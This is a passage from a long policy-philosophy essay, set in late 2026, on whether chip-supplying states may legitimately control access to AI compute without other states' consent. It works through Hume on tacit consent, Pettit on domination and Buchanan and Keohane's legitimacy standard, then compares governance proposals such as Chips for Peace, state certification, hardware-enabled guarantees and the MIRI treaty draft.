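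The truce is still in force but is being extended only for short periods. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). An earlier requirement, from April 2025, still applies to seven other rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, though the ban still applies to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved, according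 to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

China's leverage has the same weakness as the suppliers', because each threat to cut off rare earths gives other countries more reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. However, these take years to build. For outside states other than China, Chinese controls mostly add another government whose permission they may need.

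### The dilemma of control and exit

Political philosophers use *domination* to mean being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if whoever holds that power never uses it. The suppliers can dominate outside states through chips only if those states would find it very hard to do without them. But the suppliers' ability to stop anyone from building dangerous AI depends on the same difficulty.

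Defenders of chip controls who say that unhappy buyers can go elsewhere cannot also promise that the controls will stop a reckless government from training a dangerous model. Critics have a similar problem if they predict that the controls will fail because China is catching up, since they then cannot easily describe the suppliers as an authority nobody can escape. If critics are right that it is hard to get chips elsewhere, the suppliers may dominate other states and also be able to make them safer.

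Doing without the suppliers could be easy for ordinary uses of AI but hard for training the most powerful systems. The suppliers could then restrict the training runs that seem most dangerous while hospitals, schools and businesses elsewhere used open models on chips they already owned. This is roughly the situation in late 2026. Most countries can buy moderate numbers of chips without a licence and download capable models, but very few could train a leading one.

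How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly developers learn to train models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute would need about three years, or between four and five halvings, to match what the leader can do today. The next table repeats the calculation for other fractions and for a halving time of four months, in case progress is now faster.

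| Share of the leader's compute | Delay if costs halve every eight months | Delay if costs halve every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1/25 (about Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's in 2026) | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1/100 | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

The calculation assumes that the follower's compute stays the same and that it learns every new method immediately. If it also buys more chips, the delay is shorter. Chinese developers have stayed much closer to the leaders than their country's chip output would suggest, partly because they have used imported and rented Nvidia chips and learned from the outputs of American models. The American rule on renting chips, from November 2026, may widen the gap somewhat.

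Published model weights could shorten the delay for other states. A country with a thousandth of the leader's compute would take years to train an equivalent model, but it could download one as soon as any developer released the weights. The suppliers' control over a dangerous ability therefore lasts only until a developer they cannot restrict, or have chosen not to, releases a model with that ability.

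The range may also narrow if ordinary users come to need more computing power. If a hospital needs thousands of AI agents working all day, one server will no longer be enough, and a limit on large data centres will affect ordinary users too. Most buyers in Indonesia and Brazil already face a licence requirement, and the suppliers could close the range deliberately by extending that requirement to more countries.

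## What consent would require, and whether the danger excuses its absence

The critics' sixth premise is that outside states have not consented to the suppliers' power. Defenders of the suppliers can answer that these states did agree, by buying chips or by joining Pax Silica. Or they can admit that most states never agreed and argue that AI is dangerous enough to excuse acting without their consent.

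### Whether buying chips counts as agreement

*Express consent* is agreement that someone states openly, as a government does when it signs a treaty. *Tacit consent* is agreement that others infer from conduct, as when a diner orders a meal and thereby agrees to pay for it. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that someone would give if asked, or if they were reasonable and well informed.

Express consent counts only if those who give it know what they are agreeing to, can bear the consequences of refusing, and have the authority to agree. The UAE's deal with Washington meets the first two conditions fairly well, since Emirati officials negotiated the terms and had money and energy to bargain with. It meets the third less well, because Emiratis do not choose their government in free elections. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration also consented expressly, but only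 to its text. India promised to enforce its own policies, but did not promise to accept whatever export rule the United States adopts next.

Most outside states have signed nothing, so the defenders need tacit consent. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic objection to it in *Of the Original Contract*, answering writers who thought that anyone who stays in a country tacitly agrees to obey its ruler. He replied that people can consent in this way only if they think the matter depends on their choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. Saying that he consents by staying is like saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on the ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left.

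The man on the ship did not know the terms when he boarded, and he cannot get off now. The Malaysian data centre described earlier is in a similar but milder position, since by leaving it would lose future chips, whereas the man would die. It bought its chips two years before the rule on serving Chinese customers existed, so its purchase can hardly count as agreement to that rule.

A company that orders chips in December 2026 knows the rule. Its consent is closer to what Hume called the truest tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country after learning its laws. Whether a buyer could have refused depends on what it wants to do. A university that runs small models has other options, while a company that wants to train a leading model has almost none. In either case, the buyer consents only for itself. A Malaysian company that orders chips does not commit Malaysia to the rule,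 just as a Malaysian tourist who obeys French traffic law does not accept French authority over Kuala Lumpur.

Joining a club looks more like real agreement, because a government reads the declaration and signs it. But *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that a weak democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is "hardly voluntary", since staying out would harm it so much. Staying out of Pax Silica has done little harm so far. Kenya has not joined, and its universities can still buy chips without a licence, so the signatures of Chile or Kazakhstan seem fairly voluntary. They would be weaker evidence of consent if members started getting chips first in a shortage.

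Hypothetical consent doesn't help the defenders much. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients assuming the patients would agree, but nobody accepts that assumption as a substitute for asking a patient who is awake. The suppliers can likewise ask Kenya. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Imagining what states would accept is still a useful test of fairness. A government that did not know whether it would be a supplier might well accept a limit on dangerous training runs that applied to everyone, but it would have much less reason to accept one that exempted the suppliers' own companies.

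Critics should be careful in citing Hume, however, because he was not defending the peasant's right to disobey. He thought consent was the best foundation of government but had very seldom existed, since almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. He concluded that authority must also have some other foundation. If a lack of consent were enough to condemn chip controls, it would condemn nearly every state. Critics therefore have to explain why outside states should have a say in this particular decision.

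### Everyone affected, or everyone subjected

A vote cannot settle who should be allowed to vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. Political theorists have two main principles for deciding this. The *subjected principle* gives a say to everyone who must obey a rule, and the *affected principle* gives one to everyone whose interests a decision affects. If a government sets a fishing quota, for example, only its own fishermen have to obey it, but foreign fishermen whose catch changes as a result would also get a say under the affected principle. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, prefers the affected principle.

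Goodin pointed out that the affected principle is hard to apply because the people a decision actually affects depend on what is decided, so nobody can list them in advance. Peruvians lose out if the United States stops selling chips to Peru, but not if it continues. He therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. For advanced chips, that is practically everyone in the world, and the five suppliers' citizens would have about 7 per cent of the votes.

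For a state that cannot get chips, the two principles often disagree.

| Decision | Affects outsiders? | Subjects outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine to a Brazilian company | Yes | No, because only ASML has to obey |
| The United States refuses a licence to ship chips from California to Brazil | Yes | No, because only the exporter has to obey |
| The United States requires a Malaysian data centre to get a licence before it serves a Chinese customer | Yes | Yes |
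| TSMC fills American orders first in a shortage | Yes | No, because no rule is involved |

Under the subjected principle, a company allowed to buy chips under conditions has a stronger claim to a say than one barred from buying them. A supplier could therefore avoid owing anyone a say by refusing to sell at all, even though most buyers would prefer conditions to a refusal. This seems a serious weakness in the principle when the complaint is about exclusion.

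The subjected principle still gives foreigners more than its supporters may expect. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states now write many laws that apply to foreigners abroad, such as those against counterfeiting and terrorism. Under the principle, those foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws. The same reasoning applies to the American rules on re-exporting chips and renting them out. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find problems even in the best version of the principle, and treat subjection as one particular way of being affected.

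A dispute about immigration shows what else may count as subjection. Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) argues that foreigners should have a democratic say over a border because the state threatens them with force there. David Miller's *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) answers that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from coercing them, and creates no right to a vote. In his example, Jane tells Peter she won't go out with him if he chooses a Thai restaurant. Abizadeh agrees that Peter is free, but says he would not be if Jane threatened to kill or imprison him.

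Washington's threat to withhold future chips from a data centre resembles Jane's threat to stay at home. The prison terms in American export law are closer to Abizadeh's version, at least for managers who travel. In 2018, Canada arrested a Huawei executive at American request in a case connected with sanctions on Iran. Both writers also accept that a threat can coerce without force if it leaves people too few worthwhile options. A refusal to sell might therefore subject outside states to coercion, but only if they are severely dependent, and most are not yet.

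The affected principle has the opposite fault of including too much. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reports that the political scientist Robert Dahl worried about a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in American elections. Goodin himself accepts that giving everyone a vote on everything is impossible, so he suggests international law that would compensate people for the effects of decisions made elsewhere. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on officials to review the effects on outsiders. A licensing office could adopt measures like these.

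The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them also supports the suppliers in one respect. If Brazil trained an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, Dutch and Japanese people would be among those affected. The principle would therefore give them a say over what Brazil does with the chips, just as it gives Brazilians a say over chip exports.

### Power that depends on goodwill

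The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers another way to state the grievance that doesn't depend on votes. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defined freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. The slave has to worry about the master's moods and may flatter him to stay in favour. For Pettit, the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes, because nothing forces the master to take the slave's interests into account. Abizadeh uses a similar example of a happy servant who doesn't want to leave but would be beaten if she tried.

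On this account, even a well-meaning supplier dominates its buyers if only its own goodwill restrains it. Courts and parliaments in the supplier states restrain their governments, but mostly for the benefit of people at home. Brazilians who think the Dutch government is too harsh on their country, for example, cannot vote against it as Dutch citizens can.

Some philosophers reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters. If a supplier approves 90 per cent of requests and will probably continue to, they see little loss of freedom. The American record makes this view less reassuring. In less than two years, Washington announced import caps that covered Brazil, dropped them, and then introduced a licence requirement for most Brazilian buyers. Anyone who had estimated the likelihood of interference in 2024 would have had to redo the estimate twice. Brazil's government had no formal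 part in any of these decisions.

A more awkward objection is that domination is everywhere. The only plumber in a small town has some power over everyone with a leaking pipe, and nobody calls the town unfree. But the plumber's power is limited to pipes, and another plumber could move in. Chip suppliers have similarly limited power over a country that needs only a few chips, but not over one that relies on chips for almost everything.

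Pettit's idea also applies to whoever builds dangerous AI. A government or company that could cause a catastrophe, with nobody able to stop it, would have everyone else at its mercy. Abolishing chip controls could therefore replace one form of domination with a worse one. Pettit's account requires an effective check on whoever holds the controls. An independent body that heard complaints might provide that check even if outside states had no vote.

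### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane treat legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing disobedience. They reject several simple tests for it. Requiring the consent of every state would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but weak democracies may have little choice, and democracies tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A world democracy would need political institutions and a global public that do not exist.

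By their own standard, a global institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and it should do what it claims to do. Outsiders should be able to get enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

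The standard was meant for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Pax Silica makes so few rules that there is little to assess. The US Commerce Department is a national agency, but its chip rules apply in other countries and carry penalties, so it is reasonable to try the standard on it.

The department lacks the consent of several democracies that its rules cover. Brazil did not agree to the November 2026 licence requirement, and Poland and other European democracies objected to the earlier caps. For Buchanan and Keohane, this creates a strong presumption against the department's legitimacy, though they allow exceptions. For example, a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not need the consent of a democracy that was fighting one.

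The department does better on human rights, because refusing to license a chip does not normally violate anyone's right to physical security, liberty or subsistence. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the means to carry it out. The United States therefore doesn't owe every country chips merely because its companies design them.

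It does worse at achieving its stated purpose. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. American chip policy has also made exceptions, in return for payments that do not reduce the danger the controls are meant to address. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 there if the government received 25 per cent.

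The department probably does worst at providing information. Buchanan and Keohane recommend that global institutions adapt the practice of publishing draft rules and inviting comments. American export controls are largely exempt from that practice. They compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, so the buyer may reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. Outsiders cannot see the department's licence decisions or its private letters to companies, so they cannot tell whether it refused a licence because of danger or for trade reasons.

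A lot depends on the remaining test, which is whether the controls bring benefits that nothing else could. Buchanan and Keohane consider their criteria together and do not treat every one as essential. An institution that protected people from something terrible might be legitimate despite failing other tests, if the alternatives were worse. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) likewise argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from a free and fair agreement.

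In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that people often judge AI governance by whether it avoids bad outcomes and overlook how decisions are made. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short. Licensing rules for Malaysian data centres would almost certainly fail their test, however much safer the rules made the world. One can accept this and still think the rules justified for a time, just as people may approve of an emergency measure without thinking that whoever imposed it has a right to rule them.

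### What outside states have said

Outside states disagree about this control, and China has been the most openly critical. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

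China has an interest in saying this because it is the main target of the controls. In its own rare-earth rules of October 2025, China also claimed authority over foreign companies without asking their governments. But its complaint can still be accurate, and many states without China's motives share the worry about exclusion.

India has criticized unequal access but has also joined the suppliers. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance had to include access for the Global South, where computing power, skills and data were scarcest. A year later India hosted the next summit in New Delhi and signed Pax Silica during it. This is a sensible strategy for a country with a large market and few chips of its own. It also suggests that the Indian government would rather gain influence as a member than stay out on principle.

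African governments have concentrated on getting more compute. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy calls for investment in infrastructure, and a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for African AI. Funding data centres could also give these governments some authority over AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that local compute might let a state enforce AI rules even if it has no leading developers and its market is too small to influence developers elsewhere.

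In Latin America, Argentina, Chile, Panama and Paraguay have joined Pax Silica, but Brazil has not. In July 2025 Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India, and obtained a joint statement that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said there that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. The UAE, which also belongs to BRICS, later signed the San Francisco Declaration, so some governments evidently see no contradiction in supporting both approaches.

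The UN's advisory body on AI reported in September 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them. The body also wanted countries to share access to compute. According to Bernabei and colleagues, an early draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact committed states to cooperation on compute among developing countries.

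In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which writes reports on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy or deal with military uses. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every member state, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with many American allies in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

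The UN process gives every state a voice, but the Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs, and nothing in it would oblige the US Commerce Department to reconsider a refused export licence. The American government has also said that it does not want the UN to have such power. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. Critics of the chip controls could make almost the same objection to Washington's control of the chip supply.

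### The defence from danger

The best case for acting without consent does not pretend that anyone agreed. It runs as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe would cross borders.
2. A supplier may refuse to equip a project that could cause one.
3. Waiting for every state to agree could take too long.
4. The suppliers' controls reduce the danger.
5. Therefore the suppliers may control chips without everyone's consent.

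Defenders often leave the fourth premise unstated, perhaps because it seems obvious. But the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because a right to prevent a catastrophe cannot justify a policy that does little to prevent one.

The first premise is plausible. If an AI system helped someone design a contagious pathogen, the disease would spread beyond the country that trained the system. Nobody knows how likely this is. Although a tiny probability of an enormous disaster could be used to justify restricting almost anything, this probability does not look tiny enough to ignore, and governments take precautions against other rare disasters.

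The larger difficulty is that the danger might come from American companies, which own most of the world's AI compute and train many of the most capable models. Keeping chips out of Brazil does nothing to prevent an accident in California. If the risk crosses borders, Brazilians have as much reason to want a say over American training runs as Americans have to want one over Brazilian data centres.

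The second premise also seems right, within limits. A locksmith may refuse to sell tools to a customer who talks about robbing a bank, and he doesn't need the customer's consent to refuse. But that right covers only his own tools, while the United States also controls chips made in Taiwan and has asked Gulf buyers to invest in its economy.

A refusal also has to be roughly in proportion to the threat. The American rule on remote access applies to a data centre that gives Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that the Biden administration singled out for special control. With 50,000 H100s, the same run would take about two months. A customer could still pose a threat by renting from many data centres at once or by running a dangerous model that somebody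 else had trained, but a threshold this low also covers many customers who could not train a leading model with what they rent.

The history of nuclear power is good evidence for the third premise. Bernabei and colleagues note that seven years passed between the first American plan for international control in 1946 and President Eisenhower's speech proposing an atomic energy agency. Negotiating the agency's statute took three more years, and bringing it into force took another. AI has changed far more in the past four years than nuclear technology did in those eleven, so a comparable treaty could come too late.

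But even if slow negotiations justify acting before they finish, they don't justify failing to start them. The United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. Over the next four years, it voted against the UN's scientific panel and rejected the idea of global control, while its partners in Pax Silica mostly promised to encourage AI growth. A government that opposes an agreement has weak grounds for arguing that the agreement is taking too long. Even in an emergency, the United States could consult Brazil or Indonesia before changing the rules for them, which would take weeks rather than years.

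The fourth premise is the weakest, at least for the controls that exist now. The United States justified its October 2022 rules mainly by citing China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and its surveillance of its own people. These concerns are serious, but they differ from the fear that an AI system will escape human control or help terrorists. A month before the rules, Jake Sullivan said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. A government that wants such a lead has little reason to slow its own companies, and the export rules place no safety limit on what those companies train.

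Commercial motives are just as visible. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology. That is nearly the opposite of keeping dangerous capabilities away from a rival. The payments from Nvidia and AMD and the Gulf's investment promises also have more to do with money than with preventing a catastrophe.

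A policy adopted for mixed motives can still be useful. By limiting China's supply of chips, the United States has probably reduced the number of developers who can train a leading model, and fewer such developers may be easier to restrain. The controls could also make restraint harder if American companies treat their lead as a reason to go faster, or if China responds to the controls by distrusting all safety proposals. The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger.

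The defence could therefore justify withholding very large amounts of compute from any developer, at home or abroad, that would not take basic precautions. It gives less support to most of what the suppliers do now, and little to ranking countries by how friendly they are or selling exceptions.

Those who take a justified emergency measure can still owe compensation for the harm it causes. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled on a steamship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, which damaged the dock. The judges thought the crew had been right to stay, but they made the shipowner pay the dock's owner $500. By the same reasoning, a supplier that withheld chips from a harmless research hospital because it could not tell the hospital from a dangerous buyer might be acting rightly and still owe the hospital compensation.

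## Proposals that would give other states a say

Several writers have proposed institutions that would give outside states some influence before a decision is made, whereas compensation comes only afterward. Four questions help compare these designs: who writes the safety standard that a buyer has to meet, who votes on changes to it, where a state can appeal a refusal, and what stops a supplier from refusing anyway.

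### Membership in return for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from the bargain behind Eisenhower's 1953 speech on atomic energy, which promised both help with peaceful uses and controls on dangerous ones. Members of Chips for Peace would commit to regulating the most advanced AI systems at home to prevent catastrophes, and to sharing the benefits of safe systems with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to coordinating export controls on chips and cloud computing, so that non-members could not undercut the first two commitments.

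The supplier states would form the core, but most states willing to accept the package could join. Kenya, for example, would not need a chip factory to join. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be eligible.

Members would negotiate safety standards, a central organization would publish them, and each member would put them into its own law. The standards would cover only models that could contribute to a global catastrophe, leaving everything else to national policy. Both the organization's inspectors and other member states would check each member's compliance. O'Keefe also expects the most influential members to use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, including outside their own territory, so the system would still rely partly on American power.

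He is much less specific about voting. The scheme might begin as an export control group like COCOM, and he suggests that its members may later want procedures "that check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". He does not say what these procedures would be. Keeping COCOM's unanimity rule would work badly in a large group, because even rare objections from each member would block many sales. He also describes no way to appeal, although a state that breaks the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to the most advanced chips and models.

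Benefit-sharing is meant to make the bargain worth accepting. It could include cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to lead in identifying their needs. He admits that many people in the Global South think similar programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), have fallen short of their promises. In the interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he said that expecting the United States to impose its will without offering anything in return seemed unrealistic and perhaps immoral. He also noted that a model is easier to share than metal from the seabed because another copy costs almost nothing, although the data centre needed to run it is expensive.

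A state could take the benefits and leave. O'Keefe worries about a recipient leaving with chips and model weights, so he wants benefits that survive such a defection without endangering anyone. But the safest benefits for the suppliers are the ones they can withdraw. A subscription to a model in Virginia would keep Kenya dependent, whereas a data centre in Nairobi with its own copy of the weights would give it some independence. A benefit-sharing programme could therefore spend a lot of money without changing the balance of power.

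JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a response published on a Harvard law journal's website, supports the proposal but asks what the United States would gain. Poorer states might use the technology without contributing, or even use it against the United States, but China might make its own offer if the Americans didn't. The response also warns that excluded states could develop their own chips and form a rival coalition, so it recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded. This is sensible advice for keeping the scheme stable, but it is an odd way to give outside states a say. It favours states that can threaten the suppliers' position, such as China, over those with no alternative to the suppliers, such as Bolivia.

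### Certificates for countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose international standards for AI that national governments would enforce, as they already do for airlines and banks. An International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies or individual models. The proposal leaves military AI to other agreements.

The organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. These might, for instance, require a state to license training runs above 10²⁴ operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organization would check whether the state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to those states. A government that could not afford its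 own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

Trager and colleagues also consider making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But governments would then enforce mistaken findings as automatically as correct ones.

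Outside states would have seats on the organization's board, alongside the leading AI states, technical experts and civil society. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states may want more influence than this, through weighted votes, permanent seats or a consensus rule, and may refuse to join without it. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

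The larger weakness is that a certificate would not guarantee access to chips. Trager and colleagues expect exports to require one, but they also expect governments to consider other factors when they license sales. At the odds used earlier, the certificate requirement would add a sixth veto and lower the buyer's chance of getting its chips from 0.59 to 0.53. If the suppliers instead promised to sell to every certified state, the certification decision would replace the other five, and the chance would rise to 0.9. Outside states would therefore gain more from that promise than from a seat on the board.

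### Signatures inside the hardware

A supplier can break a promise to sell chips. Some designers would therefore build part of the shared decision into the chip itself, where it would be harder to break.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested in *d/acc* (2025) that large-scale AI hardware should stop working unless it received digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Consumer computers would be exempt. He wanted a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin would turn to the signature requirement only if he thought making people legally liable for the harm their AI caused was not enough.

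The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could switch off chips in Brazil while leaving those in California running. A government that persuaded one of the bodies to withhold its signature would shut down its own data centres too. Buterin contrasts this with export controls, which he thinks rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. Shared signatures would protect outside states against discrimination better than a vote on a board would, but only for chips they already have, because the United States could still refuse to sell them more.

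Buterin does not say who would choose the three bodies, so it is unclear whether Brazil would have any influence over them. Requiring all three signatures would also make the system fragile. If each body signed in 99 per cent of weeks, independently of the others, and the chips allowed no grace period, the chance of a whole year without a shutdown would be only about 21 per cent (0.99¹⁵⁶). Accepting any two signatures would raise that chance to 98 per cent, but two bodies would then have to agree to stop the chips in an emergency.

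Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would allow more detailed rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a concept in which each powerful chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors the chip's activity. The processor might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the rules could change only if enough parties, named in advance, authorized it.

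*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains most of the thinking about who those parties would be. In its basic design, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign a new set of rules. Each set expires after perhaps three months, so no one can stay on an old version. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the existing ones. Without that option, one approver could threaten to let everyone's chips lock down.

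Smaller states could share one approver's place. If the other approvers were the United States, China and the EU, this bloc would have a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/4 for changes to the rules, the same as the United States. Its members would have to share that influence, but they have none now. The veto would protect them only against changes. If the original rules favoured the suppliers, the bloc could not improve them without the suppliers' approval. Unanimity would also mean that the approver least worried about a danger could block a rule against it.

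Aarne and Petrie also consider a supermajority vote. If there were ten votes and a change needed seven, a state with four votes could block it alone. A state with one vote could not, so the others could slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to protect themselves from this. Smaller states would have the same reason to insist but less power to secure those votes.

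They also suggest a baseline of permitted computation that no later rule could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. It might cover small clusters of chips and models already known to be safe. A university in Nairobi could benefit more from this baseline than from a share of a vote. But it would be very hard to build into early versions, and even harder to write code that recognized and rejected any future rule that discriminated against a particular state.

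Some dangers might require licences for individual users, which would bring discrimination back. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a user would lose access only if all of them refused. The next table compares this rule with two others, assuming that five states judge each user independently, each with 90% accuracy.

| Rule for granting a licence | Chance that a harmless user gets it | Chance that a dangerous user does not |
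|---|---|---|
| All five states must approve | 0.59 | 0.99999 |
| Any one state can approve | 0.99999 | 0.59 |
| Three of the five must approve | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Any of these rules, if four states always follow the fifth | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A majority rule does well on both counts only if the states decide independently. If four of them follow Washington, the choice of rule makes no difference.

Buyers would also have to trust that the chips contained no hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy would be for two rival blocs to each supply a security processor, and for the chip to shut down if the processors' outputs did not match. A buyer such as Indonesia could then trust the chip without trusting either the United States or China, as long as the two did not collude.

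Locks of this kind do not bind all states equally. States that can make chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing some without the mechanism, though Aarne and Petrie think the others would at least see this coming and have time to react. A buyer with no chip industry could not leave this way, so it would remain bound by rules that the suppliers could eventually escape.

### Starting with two great powers, or without them

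*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the United States and China, so the suppliers as a group would not have to be made responsible for AI safety. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

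MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Within 120 days, each party would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors could visit. The American rule on remote access discussed earlier starts at about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's limit.

Under the treaty, monitors would track new chips from the factories onward, and parties would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. MIRI's draft would presume approval for chip sales between parties, but not for sales of chipmaking machines, because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. If Brazil joined, it could therefore expect to receive monitored chips, but not necessarily the machines to make its own.

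An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set overall policy by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. The head could change the limits at once in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the council's approval. Other states might join the council later, and until then it could invite some of them to take part in debates. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve each monitored training run in writing, so an Indian company would need permission from both countries to train a medium-sized model in Bangalore.

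The United States and China would each have a voting power index of 1/2, and every other state would have 0. Even Taiwan would have no vote, though Scher and colleagues hope it would accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for nuclear facilities. They defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. The draft includes a process for resolving disputes, but a state that wanted a permanent change to the limits would still have to persuade both council members.

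Yet the treaty would improve on today's export controls for outside states in one way, by applying the same ban to companies in California and Shenzhen as to companies in São Paulo. Brazilians would have no more say than they do now, but the states with power over them would have to accept the same limits.

In 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues proposed that a coalition of middle powers could start an agreement against superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China, and use trade restrictions to encourage others to join. The idea is somewhat plausible for chips because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom could all belong to the coalition. Together they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory that American companies need, which none of them could safely do alone. Brazil or Indonesia could add a large market but not a chokepoint,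 and would probably have less influence than the Netherlands.

Such a coalition would also need a common standard, which its likely members do not have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that their rules covered similar subjects but differed in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that defined which models their rules covered, fifteen used a written description or the kind of content a model produced. Only the EU and South Korea combined a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. An inspector deciding whether to approve or stop a training run needs something like that threshold, so most members would have to adopt a kind of rule they have not yet written.

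### A world agency or no joint control

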